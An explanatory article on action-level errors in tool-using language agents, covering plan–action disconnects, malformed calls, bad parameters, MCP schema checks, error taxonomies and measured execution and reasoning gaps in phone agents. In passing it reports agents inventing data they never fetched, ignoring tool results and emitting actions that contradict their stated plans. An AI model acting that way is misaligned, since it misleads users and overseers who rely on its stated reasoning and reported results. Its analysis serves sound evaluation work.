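# Action-Level Errors in Tool-Using Language Agents: Plan–Action Disconnect, Malformed Actions and Bad Parameters

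## How a language agent turns text into an action

A language agent is a language model that repeatedly writes text, calls software tools and reads what they return, until it finishes the task or something stops it. The tools might search a database, send an email, edit a file or tap a button on a screen. The agent uses a tool by writing a tool call, or action, which is a short piece of structured text that names one tool and supplies the values to run it with. An agent can read a request correctly, announce the right next step and still get the call wrong. The call may do something other than what the agent announced (a plan–action disconnect), break the format that the software accepts (a malformed action), or have the right form but contain a wrong value (a bad parameter).

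In a simple example, a travel company's support agent has a tool called `cancel_booking`. On 5 December 2026, a customer asks the agent to cancel booking B-204 as of that day and put the refund on the card. The agent can do both with one correct call to the tool.

### The loop

The model produces only text. *How tool use works*, a guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The model outputs a request, and either the developer's program or the provider's servers carry it out.

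In each round of the loop, the program sends the model its instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's message. The model may reason first, and then it writes either a final answer or a tool call. For a tool call, the program parses the text, checks it against the tool's declared format, runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. It then sends the whole conversation back to the model for the next round. On Anthropic's interface, the program keeps running tools and sending results back while the `stop_reason` field is `tool_use`, and any other value ends the loop. Developers can also cap the number of rounds. Yagubyan (2026) set the cap at ten in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* A trace is the full record of one run, with its inputs, reasoning, calls and results.

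Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software draws one according to those probabilities, and that token becomes part of the input for the next step. The same process produces the reasoning, the announced plan and the call, so when an agent has written "refund to the card" and then fills in the refund field, the software has to draw the word "card" again. The earlier text makes that very likely, but ordinary sampling doesn't guarantee it.

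Yagubyan measured how much the draws matter by giving six models the same 19 tasks ten times each, with simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. The runs mostly agreed on which tools to call and in what order (a mean similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical sequences), but agreed less on the arguments (0.69). Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because two runs that call different tools at the same step score zero for arguments too. Search queries, date formats and message wording changed from run to run, but most of the variation was harmless, and agreement on arguments had no significant relation to whether the agent got the task right. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are well behind today's.

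Yagubyan ran them at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature controls how random the draws are. Users can no longer always lower it, because Anthropic's newest models reject any non-default value, according to *Thinking*, the company's guide to the models' reasoning features.

### From written thoughts to hidden reasoning

The practice of writing a thought before each action goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). *ReAct* starts with an agent that has a set of actions *A*, such as looking up a Wikipedia page, and expands the set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is all possible language. An action from *L* is a thought. It does not affect the outside world or return an observation; it only adds to the text on which the model conditions its next step. The model, Google's PaLM-540B, had no special training for this. It followed the style of a few hand-written examples in its prompt, each a series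 of thoughts, actions and observations. Its actions were plain strings such as `search[entity]` and `finish[answer]`.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage, the model answered 27.4% correctly with thoughts and 25.7% without them. On the fact-checking set FEVER, the figures were 60.9% and 58.9%. These gains are small, and a later critique, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), disputed the source of ReAct's results. It attributed performance on tasks such as the text-based household game ALFWorld to how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the task, rather than to interleaving thoughts with actions or to the content of the thoughts. A thought written directly before an action in a trace may therefore not have produced that action.

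Language agents still interleave reasoning and actions, though this now comes from training more than from prompting. OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini to use tools "natively within their chain of thought", according to its *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide*. With native tool calling, the model learns a syntax for calls, and the provider's interface returns each call in a separate field from any prose, so developers don't have to extract `search[entity]` from a paragraph. The strict alternation of thought, action and observation has also loosened. GPT-6 can continue reasoning or call other tools while an earlier call is pending, a feature OpenAI introduces in *GPT-6 Astra*.

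The biggest change for anyone studying errors is that the reasoning is now mostly hidden. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that the company's interface does not show raw reasoning tokens, though developers can ask for a summary. Anthropic also withholds the raw text. Its newest models return empty reasoning blocks by default, and developers who ask for the content get a summary written by a different model. Google's interface may return the reasoning as an encrypted "thought signature", which, for Gemini 3 models, developers must send back unchanged during tool use (Google's *Thought signatures*). Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reveal more of their reasoning. OpenAI's gpt-oss writes its raw reasoning to one channel and its function calls to another, according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

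Some plans remain visible because several of Anthropic's current models can write a progress update just before a call, describing what the model has found and what it will do next. Anthropic warns that the model can skip these updates, that it writes fewer of them in long chains of calls, and that here too the developer receives a summary. The stated plan, meaning the next step the agent announces in its reasoning or reply, may therefore reach an investigator as a summary or not at all. If a summary doesn't match the call, the error could be in the summary.

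### Declaring a tool

A model knows a tool only through its declaration and its results. It never receives the code behind it. The declaration consists of a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which lists the tool's parameters, their types and which of them are required. Developers write the schema in JSON Schema, a standard notation for describing data in JSON, which in turn is a common text format made of named fields and their values. For the travel company's tool the whole declaration could look like this:

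```json
{
  "name": "cancel_booking",
  "description": "Cancels a booking and refunds the customer.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "booking_id": { "type": "string" },
      "refund_to": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["card", "voucher"]
      },
      "effective_date": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Day the cancellation takes effect, as YYYY-MM-DD"
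      }
    },
    "required": ["booking_id", "refund_to", "effective_date"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The `enum` line restricts the refund to two values, and the last line forbids any field that the schema does not list. The date's type is `string`, so any text will pass. The YYYY-MM-DD format appears only in the description, which the model reads but the validating software ignores. A more careful developer would add a pattern for the date that requires four digits, a hyphen and so on, but JSON Schema has no way to require that the date be in the future.

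Providers turn these declarations back into text. OpenAI inserts them into the system message, the block of standing instructions at the start of the conversation, "in a syntax the model has been trained on", according to OpenAI's *Function calling*. They take up room there, and OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn because accuracy is higher when the list is short. Anthropic publishes schemas for a few common tools, such as running shell commands and editing files, and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with them. It reports that Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing. `cancel_booking` is a custom tool, so it doesn't have this advantage.

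Different people often build the tool and the agent, and a shared standard saves them from writing a new connection for every pair. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, has become the usual choice. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's developer kits. In the current specification, described in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a server is a program that offers tools. The agent's software sends the server a `tools/list` request and gets the tool declarations back. When the model picks a tool, the software sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments.

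The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol also gave models slightly more to get right, because it removed sessions from the protocol (*Key Changes*, 2026). A server that has to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, now issues an identifier like `bsk_a1b2c3`, and the model has to reproduce it exactly as an ordinary argument in every later call.

### One call, from request to result

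For booking B-204, a correct stated plan would be: "I'll cancel booking B-204 with effect from today, 5 December 2026, and refund the card." The call that carries it out is:

```json
{
  "name": "cancel_booking",
  "arguments": {
    "booking_id": "B-204",
    "refund_to": "card",
    "effective_date": "2026-12-05"
  }
}
```

Providers format tool calls differently. Anthropic puts the arguments in a field called `input`, while OpenAI sends them as a JSON string that the developer's code has to decode. The call goes through the same steps in both cases, and it can go wrong at any of them.

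1. Instruction. The model needs the booking number, the refund method and today's date. If the program leaves out the date, the model has to guess, and it can guess badly. The code editor Cursor typically sent dates in 2024 when users gave only a day and a month, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a proposal that has since become part of the standard.

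2. Reasoning. The model could settle on the wrong step, such as moving the booking to another day. That is a poor plan, and a call that carries it out faithfully is not an action-level error.

3. Emitted call. The plan is right, but the model writes `voucher` in the refund field. The call is now perfectly valid and contradicts the sentence before it.

4. Parsing. A missing bracket makes the call unreadable. So does a response that reaches its token limit halfway through the arguments. A call can also turn up in the wrong place: with its reasoning switched off, Claude Opus 5 occasionally writes a tool call as plain text, Anthropic notes, and a program that looks only in the call field will not find it.

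5. Schema check. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Try, Check and Retry*, use a checker that covers the basics. The tool's name must exist, the argument names must match the declaration with every required one present, and each value must have the declared type. `cancelBooking` fails, as does a call without `refund_to` or one that gives the booking number as the bare number 204. A full JSON Schema check would also reject `credit card` as a refund method. But `5 December 2026` passes, because it is a string, and so does booking `B-240`. Some providers can rule out schema violations earlier, by blocking invalid tokens while the model writes (constrained decoding), and that does nothing about `B-240` either.

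6. Execution. The tool's own code may catch what the schema let through, for instance by refusing a date it cannot read. It may also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent, such as a booking system that is down. If B-240 exists and the tool does not check whose booking it is, the tool cancels it.

7. Result. The program sends the outcome back to the model, which can misread it. When the outcome is an error, the model can correct the call only if the message reaches it.

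MCP's rules for that last step have changed. The protocol separates protocol errors, such as a call to an unknown tool, from tool execution errors, which come back as an ordinary result with an error flag. The rules allow the agent's software to show the model protocol errors and recommend that it show execution errors. The older rules didn't make clear which kind of error invalid arguments were, and when a server treated them as protocol errors, the model often got no explanation of what was wrong. For this reason, Cursor sent the same rejected date three times in a row. Under the current specification, a date in the wrong format is an execution error, and the message goes back to the model so that it can try again. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, Claude usually retries an invalid call two or three times, with corrections, before apologising to the user.

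All of this depends on software detecting that the call was wrong. If the agent wrongly sends `voucher`, the tool issues a voucher and reports success, so the model gets no error message to learn from.

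## What counts as an action-level error

Four yes-or-no questions about a single call determine whether the agent made its error in the call itself or at an earlier or later step. A call can fail one question and pass another.

### Four tests for one call

1. Does the call parse? The agent's software must be able to read the text as a tool name and a set of arguments.
2. Does it satisfy the schema? The name must belong to a declared tool, and the arguments must meet every condition in that tool's schema.
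3. Does it carry out the stated plan? The call must do what the agent last announced as its next step, with the values the agent gave.
4. Does it suit the task and the current state? The call must be a sensible step towards what the user asked for, with correct values, given the conversation so far and the contents of the system it acts on.

A program can run the first two tests on its own. The third requires a person or another model to compare the call with the agent's words. The fourth requires knowing what the customer wanted and what is in the booking system.

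A malformed action fails the first or second test, and a plan–action disconnect fails the third. A bad parameter passes the first two and fails the fourth because of an argument's value. A schema violation is always a malformed action, even when the violation is in a value, so "bad parameter" covers only wrong values that the schema allows. The boundary is there because full schema validation catches every malformed action but no bad parameters.

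The table lists the combinations for the customer who wants booking B-204 cancelled from 5 December 2026 and the money refunded to the card. The plan and the call are correct unless a row shows a change. When a call parses but breaks the schema, the last two tests apply to its evident meaning.

| Parses | Fits schema | Carries out plan | Suits task | `cancel_booking` variant | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
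| yes | yes | yes | yes | Plan and call both correct | none |
| yes | yes | yes | no | Plan: B-240. Call: `B-240` | bad parameter |
| yes | yes | no | no | Plan: card. Call: `voucher` | disconnect and bad parameter |
| yes | yes | no | yes | Plan: voucher. Call: `card` | disconnect |
| yes | no | yes | yes | Plan: card. Call: `credit card` | malformed action |
| yes | no | yes | no | Plan: B-240, card. Call: `B-240`, `credit card` | malformed action |
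| yes | no | no | no | Plan: card. Call: `travel voucher` | malformed action and disconnect |
| yes | no | no | yes | Plan: voucher. Call: `credit card` | malformed action and disconnect |
| no | – | – | – | The closing bracket is missing | malformed action |

A disconnect can occur together with either of the other two errors. If the agent plans a card refund and then sends `voucher`, it has an execution gap, because its reasoning implies the correct action but it emits the wrong one. In a reasoning gap, the agent plans a voucher and then sends `card`. The customer still gets the right refund, but anyone who relies on the stated plan to predict the agent's action is misled.

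The agent can also choose a tool that doesn't match its plan. If it says it will cancel a booking but calls `move_booking` with a valid booking number and date, the error is a plan–action disconnect rather than a bad parameter, because no change to the arguments would make the call cancel the booking.

### AgentErrorTaxonomy

The three error types correspond to the action part of the AgentErrorTaxonomy, which Kunlun Zhu and colleagues introduced in *AgentDebug*, a paper from 2025 that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They sort errors by the part of the agent's work in which the error arises, and they call these parts modules. There are five, and the project's code page, ulab-uiuc's *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures*, lists the error types in each:

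- Memory: hallucination, failure to retrieve something, and over-simplification. An agent that forgets which places it has visited has a memory error.
- Reflection: misjudging progress or misinterpreting an outcome.
- Planning: inefficient plans and ignored constraints.
- Action: format errors, parameter errors and misalignment, which is the plan–action disconnect.
- System: step limits, tool failures and errors in the environment.

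The modules serve a different purpose from the four tests, because *AgentDebug* uses them to find the root cause of a failed run. Suppose the agent reads "B-204" at the start of a long conversation, later recalls it as "B-240", and plans and calls accordingly. The call contains a bad parameter, but the error arose in memory, so the root cause is better attributed to the memory module. A count of root causes would therefore show fewer parameter errors than a count based on checking every call.

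Zhu and colleagues built a test set of 200 failed runs to go with the taxonomy. *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting agent failures, describes the runs as labeled by experts. According to ulab-uiuc, 100 of the runs come from the household game ALFWorld, 50 from GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, and 50 from WebShop, a simulated online shop. ALFWorld actions are short text commands with no JSON Schema, so a "format error" there is a command that the game cannot parse.

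### One error, several labels

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, also distinguish three kinds of action failure for AgentScope, their system for diagnosing failed runs. An action mismatch is an action that contradicts the agent's reasoning. An invocation issue is an incorrect call that fails or does something unintended, which covers both malformed actions and bad parameters. An execution failure is a runtime error in the tool or action, which can happen even when the call was correct, for example if the booking system was down.

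The test for a mismatch also covers more than whether the action follows the stated plan. A model judge (a language model that labels another model's output) checks whether the action's type fits the intent of the previous step, whether the tool is appropriate and whether the action advances the task. If an agent says it will issue a voucher refund and then does so, it has followed its plan, but the judge could still report a mismatch if the customer didn't ask for a voucher.

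Kokane, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ToolScan*, left plans out and compared calls with annotated correct answers. Their benchmark has 150 queries about films, patents, travel and other subjects, and human annotators marked more than one correct path where several existed. They defined seven error types:

- an invalid format
- an invented function name
- an invented argument name
- an argument of the wrong type
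- an incorrect argument value
- too few calls to complete the task
- the same call repeated

When a user wanted jokes about food, GPT-3.5 requested the category `workplace`, which is a bad parameter. xLAM, a model trained for tool calling, sent the text `"True"` where the tool required the Boolean value `True`. This is a malformed action because the value has the wrong type. Invalid formats and invented names also make an action malformed. Missing and repeated calls are faults in the run as a whole.

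Kokane and colleagues' category of incorrect argument values includes both malformed actions and bad parameters, because it also covers missing required arguments, which violate the schema. Their software checks each call's format, function name, argument names and types before running it. A request for workplace jokes passes all of these checks. Some wrong values are omissions. Several models ignored optional arguments, such as sorting or a limit on results, and so accepted the tool's defaults. The schema permits this, so leaving out the sorting argument is a bad parameter if the user asked for a particular order.

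For each query, the score on an error type is 1 − *e*/*N*, where *e* is the number of calls that contain the error and *N* is the maximum number of steps allowed, so 1 means no errors. Because *N* is the step limit rather than the number of calls made, the score understates the error rate in short runs. For example, two bad calls out of five give 0.8 under a limit of ten steps. The scores are now mainly of historical interest. The best model, a GPT-4 preview from January 2024, completed 73% of the queries, made no format errors, and scored 0.93 or 0.94 on wrong names, types and values. The most common problem across the models was making too few calls.

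The definitions in these three works lead to different labels for the same `cancel_booking` error:

| What happened | *AgentDebug* | Bi and colleagues | Kokane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing bracket missing | format error | invocation issue | invalid format |
| `refund_to` left out | format or parameter error | invocation issue | incorrect argument value |
| Plan: card. Call: `voucher` | misalignment, perhaps also parameter error | action mismatch | incorrect argument value |
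| `B-240` in plan and call | parameter error, or memory error by root cause | invocation issue | incorrect argument value |
| Correct call, booking system down | tool failure | execution failure | none |

Researchers also disagree about how to classify a call that cannot be parsed. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) counts it as a system-level error, along with trouble fetching web pages, although the model wrote the unreadable text. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, counts it as a decision-level failure, separate from calls to nonexistent tools or with invalid parameters. *OSReward* (2026), which covers agents that operate a screen, has a class of action errors in which the plan and the target are right but the command is wrong. This class includes both commands with invalid syntax and well-formed commands with the wrong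 keystrokes or click coordinates.

Some category names are misleading. *AgentRx* (2026) has a category for failures of plan adherence, but the plan is the one required by the task or the company's policy. An agent that announces a forbidden step and then takes it therefore fails to adhere to the plan, even though its action matches its own stated plan. *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) has a category called "incorrect target", but its example is a clear plan–action disconnect, in which the agent's thought is to go to place A and its action searches for place B. The same paper counts a valid action taken before its preconditions hold as an action error, while ulab-uiuc gives "selecting impossible actions" as an example of a planning error.

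*TRACE*, by Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues, uses much broader categories. It analyses around 10,000 runs by seven models, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Kimi-K2.5, on four benchmarks. It divides the failures into action–plan failures, monitoring failures and failures to evaluate the outcome, and links each type to skills such as keeping track of state or following policy. This helps someone deciding what to train. But because only three categories cover all failures, "action–plan failure" doesn't identify which of the four tests a call failed, and it isn't another name for plan–action disconnect.

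A survey respondent in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) proposed a distinction that supports separating schema violations from wrong values: syntactic failures break a format, schema or interface contract, while semantic failures are valid in structure but wrong for the task. This was one person's suggestion, but it fits what software can detect, since checking an action's structure reveals only the first kind.

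Pooling results across studies easily loses this distinction. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) collects more than sixty error categories from 27 papers and groups them into six clusters, one of them for tool invocation and parameters. It merges invented function names with incorrect numbers of function calls because it treats both as failures to identify the right tool, although a validator rejects an invented name and not a surplus call.

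Even with written definitions, people don't always choose the same label for an error. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) classified 1,196 failures from GitHub into 65 types. When two people independently labelled 150 of them, their agreement on the type had a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In a pilot, kappa was only 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of ambiguous boundary cases. Small differences between published error rates may therefore reflect how annotators classified borderline cases.

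### Hard cases

An agent that plans the wrong step and carries it out faithfully has made a planning error, not an action-level error, even though the call fails the fourth test. The case is less clear when the agent plans the right step with a wrong value, such as when it announces a voucher refund and issues one. A workable rule is to check whether changing only the argument values would fix the call. It would in the voucher example, so the call has a bad parameter. If the agent needed a different tool or should not have made a call, and the call matches what it announced, the error is in the plan.

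When a tool requires a different date format, `5 December 2026` counts as a bad parameter if only the tool's description states the format, but as a malformed action if the schema enforces it with a pattern. A company that tightens its schemas may therefore see malformed actions rise and bad parameters fall even though the agent hasn't changed. Differences between schemas can skew comparisons between toolsets in the same way.

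Whether an invented parameter name makes a call malformed also depends on the schema. A call with `refund_method` in place of `refund_to` is malformed under any schema that requires `refund_to`. An extra field such as `reason` makes the call in the example malformed only because the schema forbids undeclared fields. JSON Schema allows them by default, so without that restriction the call would pass. If the tool then ignores the field, the cancellation goes through as intended. If the tool acts on the field and the value is wrong, the field is a bad parameter. Kokane and colleagues would record an incorrect argument name in all these cases.

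Sometimes an agent writes "I'll cancel the booking now" and ends its turn without making a call. This is a disconnect because the agent stopped instead of carrying out its stated plan, even though there is no call to parse or validate. Bi and colleagues likewise include a missing action among their subtypes of mismatch. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), on evaluating agents' goals, plans and actions, treats a failure to call a tool as a tool usage error and notes that it can lead the agent to make up the data it never fetched. If the agent writes out the whole call as ordinary text, the error is a malformed action, because the agent tried to act but used a form that the software does not recognise as a call.

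An agent may also change its plan before making a call. Suppose it plans a card refund, rereads the conversation, notices that the customer has since asked for a voucher, and sends `voucher`. The third test uses the last plan before the call, so there is no disconnect. An investigator who sees only the first plan, because the provider hides the later reasoning, would wrongly find one. If the record lacks the last plan before the call, the result of the third test is "unknown". *MemGen* (2025), a paper on memory for agents, uses a wider category, think-act inconsistency, which also includes a final answer that conflicts with the agent's earlier deliberation. A late change of plan is easier to mistake for an error under that definition.

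Finally, a tool can reject a correct call. When an agent sends a valid request to an outside service that has changed or is unavailable, Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the service. The call passes all four tests as long as the agent used the declaration it had. If the agent then keeps repeating the call and ignores the error message, they attribute that to the agent's failure to regulate itself. A rejection because B-204 was already cancelled differs from a service failure because the tool works, but the call does not suit the current state.

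### Failures just outside the call

An agent can also fail by not calling a tool it needs, by calling one it doesn't need, or by ignoring a good result. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measures these failures with 1,000 single-turn tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needs a tool, and the simulated tool returns a value that differs from the one the model has probably memorised, such as an unexpected share price. This difference makes it possible to detect when a model has answered from memory. The other 250 tasks offer the same tools, but the model should answer without them.

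Each response on a task that needs a tool gets one of four labels. It is clean if the model calls the expected tool and uses the result. It is a tool skip if no valid call is executed, a result-ignore if the model makes the call but doesn't use the returned data, and an output fabrication if the model adds invented details to that data. The label comes from a vote among a fixed set of rules and two model judges.

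Grok-4.3 had the highest clean rate of the 19 models, 86.33%. It skipped the tool in 11.80% of cases, ignored the result in 1.74% and fabricated output in 0.13%. Skipping was the most common of these failures for every model except Llama-3.1-8B, which ignored 30.43% of results. The rate of unneeded calls was at most 1.61% for every model outside the Llama 3.1 family. Llama-3.1-70B called a tool on 77.73% of the tasks that required none, while Qwen2.5-72B, which is about the same size, never did.

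Ignored results and fabrications occur after the call, which may itself have been correct. An unneeded call can parse, fit the schema and follow the agent's plan, and changing its parameter values would not fix it, so it belongs with planning errors. Skips are harder to classify because Soni counts any response without a valid executed call as a skip, whether the model never attempted a call or the software could not read its attempt. Two models left out of the ranking made no clean executed calls on the tasks that needed them, yet some of their answers began with "Per" and a tool's name, followed by plausible figures. Soni suspects that the parser was partly responsible for the lack of calls from one of them, mistral-7b.

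A clean response can still contain an action-level error. The definition has no condition on the arguments, so a response that calls the right tool with a wrong value could count as clean if the simulated tool still returned the expected data.

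## When the action does not match the stated plan

An agent can depart from its stated plan in four ways. It can call a different tool, call the right tool with different values, make no call at all, or make a call it never announced. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Look the Same*, gave each of these a label for a model judge to apply. The travel company's agent could earn all four:

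- Tool mismatch: the agent says it will look up booking B-204 and calls `cancel_booking`.
- Parameter mismatch: it says the cancellation takes effect on 5 December and sends `2026-12-15`.
- Omission: it says it will cancel the booking, then ends its turn without a call.
- Hallucinated action: the customer asks how much a refund would be, and the agent cancels the booking without having mentioned cancelling.

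A fifth label, "consistent", covers calls that match the announcement and turns that contain neither an announcement nor a call.

Agents don't always alternate between one sentence and one call, so the judge also gets three rules. If the agent announces a call and then keeps reasoning, the judge counts an omission only if the call never comes during that turn. A call is not hallucinated if its purpose or arguments come from an earlier turn. If the agent writes two thoughts and then makes two calls, the second call may carry out the second thought. A program that compared each call only with the sentence before it could report a false error in any of these cases.

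The last two labels also depend on a complete record, since a call can look unannounced only because the provider hides the reasoning.

Yang and colleagues published no rates for the labels, either per model or overall, because they were studying whether models trained on another model's outputs pick up its habits. They compared 18 models with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on simulated customer-service tasks, and the judge scored from 1 to 5 how similar two models were in how their tool calls followed from what they wrote. Two models that both omit announced calls get a high score, and so do two that never omit them. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 3.72 and Qwen3-30B 2.76, but these scores don't measure how often either model broke its plan.

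### Exact match and ground-truth alignment

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, did measure rates, in agents that operate Android phones. At each step such an agent receives a screenshot, writes out its reasoning and emits an action, such as a tap at a pair of coordinates. The measurement works as follows:

1. Record the agent's reasoning *c* and its action *a*. The benchmark supplies the reference action *r*, which is the annotated correct action for that step.
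2. Compare *a* with *r*. If the type of action and its parameters both match, the step counts as an exact match (EM).
3. Give *c* to a second model, the evaluator, along with the screenshot and any history. The evaluator outputs the action that the reasoning most probably implies, *f*(*c*).
4. Compare *f*(*c*) with *r* by the same rule. If they match, the step counts towards ground-truth alignment (GTA).

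Each step therefore falls into one of four quadrants. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, with these results:

| Steps | Reasoning implies the reference action | Action matches the reference | Quadrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | yes | yes | ideal |
| 6–7 | yes | no | execution gap |
| 8 | no | yes | reasoning gap |
| 9–10 | no | no | both wrong |

Over *N* steps, the four rates are:

```
EM  = (1/N) × number of steps where a = r
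GTA = (1/N) × number of steps where f(c) = r
EG  = (1/N) × number of steps where f(c) = r and a ≠ r
RG  = (1/N) × number of steps where f(c) ≠ r and a = r
```

In the example, the action is right in six of the ten steps and the reasoning in seven, so EM is 0.6 and GTA is 0.7. The execution gap (EG) is 0.2 and the reasoning gap (RG) is 0.1. GTA minus EM always equals EG minus RG, here 0.1, because GTA is the share of ideal steps plus EG, and EM is the same share plus RG.

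The difference between GTA and EM shows which gap is larger but not how large either one is. On the AndroidControl benchmark, the agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B had nearly equal scores, with an EM of 76.10% and a GTA of 76.22%. Yet its execution gap was 5.53% and its reasoning gap was 5.41%, so its reasoning and action disagreed in at least 10.94% of steps.

The sum of the two gaps is a minimum for the rate of disconnects, as long as the evaluator reads the reasoning correctly. The real rate could be higher because neither gap counts disconnects in the "both wrong" quadrant. In step 9, the agent might plan to open the settings and open them when it should have opened the camera. That action is wrong, but it matches the plan. In step 10, the agent might plan to open the settings but open the contacts instead, which is a disconnect.

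"Exact" match also allows some tolerance. In one published example, the agent tapped about 50 pixels from the annotated point and still got credit.

### Results on three phone benchmarks

Dong and colleagues tested six models from three families of openly available agents: AgentCPM-GUI, UI-TARS and GUI-Owl. They used three benchmarks, AITZ (4,724 steps), CAGUI (4,516 steps in Chinese apps) and AndroidControl (10,161 steps). In the model names, SFT means supervised fine-tuning (training on demonstrations) and DPO means direct preference optimization (training on pairs of better and worse outputs). Each cell gives the execution gap, then the reasoning gap, as percentages of all steps.

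| Model | AITZ | CAGUI | AndroidControl |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 3.51 / 9.38 | 2.28 / 8.13 | 8.68 / 3.41 |
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 7.73 / 9.44 | 9.08 / 2.57 | 9.18 / 2.45 |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 8.48 / 10.57 | 10.35 / 2.44 | 9.15 / 2.85 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 11.85 / 4.69 | 15.32 / 2.06 | 5.53 / 5.41 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 10.29 / 5.12 | 21.75 / 2.88 | 12.31 / 4.74 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 12.19 / 5.76 | 18.29 / 2.64 | 10.43 / 6.18 |

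GTA was above EM in 14 of the 18 combinations, so the execution gap was usually larger. The two gaps combined range from 10.41% of steps (AgentCPM-GUI on CAGUI) to 24.63% (GUI-Owl-7B on CAGUI). Dong and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is turning correct reasoning into a precise action.

The largest execution gaps were on CAGUI, among models without AgentCPM-GUI's training on Chinese interfaces. Dong and colleagues attribute this to difficulty connecting reasoning to unfamiliar screens. An agent that plans to tap the search button but misses it has failed to carry out its plan, but reminding it to follow the plan wouldn't help, because it needs to tap more accurately.

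In the four exceptions, the agents more often took the right action after reasoning that pointed to a different one. All four involve AgentCPM-GUI or the two older UI-TARS models, and three are on AITZ. Dong and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning taught these models shortcuts to the right action, which they follow regardless of their written reasoning. They ran no experiment to isolate this cause. Testing whether the reasoning produces the action at all would require altering the reasoning.

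The evidence that larger models have smaller gaps is weaker than the paper suggests. Dong and colleagues also compared UI-TARS models with 2, 7 and 72 billion parameters on AndroidControl. They report that the reasoning and execution gaps both shrank with every increase in size, and that the execution gap was still above 10% at 72 billion. This is inconsistent with the table, where the two 7-billion-parameter models have execution gaps of 9.18% and 9.15% on the same benchmark. If the gap shrank with size, it should be lower than that at 72 billion. The GUI-Owl results are mixed. Going from 7 to 32 billion parameters reduced the execution gap on CAGUI and AndroidControl but raised it on AITZ, and the reasoning gap grew on two of the three benchmarks.

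### Reading an action out of the reasoning

All of these rates depend on the evaluator, AgentCPM-GUI-8B, which is also one of the six models in the study. It needs the screenshot because a thought such as "tap the confirm button" contains no coordinates. Dong and colleagues chose it because its training data included recorded runs on graphical interfaces, paired with reasoning. But it can also choose the next action from a screenshot alone. If an agent's reasoning is vague, the evaluator may find the right tap by itself, and the agent is then credited with reasoning it never did, which would inflate the execution gap. The formula for *f*(*c*) leaves out the user's instruction, which limits how much the evaluator can work out alone, although the reasoning often repeats the goal.

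The evaluator can also err in the other direction. If it misreads clear reasoning, it will label an ideal step a reasoning gap and miss a real execution gap. When AgentCPM-GUI interprets its own reasoning about the same screen, it may repeat the same action, which would make it look more consistent than the other agents.

To address such doubts, Dong and colleagues compared the evaluator with human judgments. They sampled 200 steps from each benchmark for each of three models, or 1,800 in all. Two people independently judged whether the reasoning implied the reference action. The researchers discarded steps where the two disagreed or either found the question undecidable, which left 1,431. On these, the evaluator's agreement with the human verdict ranged from 77.36% (AgentCPM-GUI on AITZ) to 93.83% (GUI-Owl-7B on AndroidControl).

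The evaluator clearly does better than chance. But the discarded fifth of the sample probably contained the hardest cases, so its accuracy across all steps is likely lower. The human judges also saw the reference action, with the correct tap highlighted on the screenshot. A vague thought can seem to point to an answer the reader already knows, so the judges and the evaluator may have been too lenient on the same steps.

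The evaluator's errors are also about as large as the gaps it measures. For GUI-Owl-7B on CAGUI, its verdict differed from the human one in 21.11% of the checked steps, and the execution gap was 21.75%. In the worst case, where every such error created a false execution gap, less than one percentage point of the gap would be real. The same calculation leaves about six points for GUI-Owl-7B on AndroidControl and five for UI-TARS-1.5-7B on CAGUI. In the other six combinations of model and dataset that people checked, evaluator errors could account for the whole execution gap. Errors in the opposite direction make this worst case unlikely, but the paper gives only overall accuracy, so the size of the correction is unknown. The results are good evidence that execution gaps exist, but poor evidence for ranking two models whose gaps differ by a few points.

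Another problem is that *f*(*c*) is always a single action, while an agent's reasoning is often compatible with several. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) kept an agent's reasoning fixed and sampled the tool call that followed it 16 times. On average, the calls fell into 2.9 to 3.4 groups with different meanings. These agents answered questions about images and text rather than operating phones. But if a thought is compatible with three calls, an agent can carry out its plan and still choose a different action from the evaluator's.

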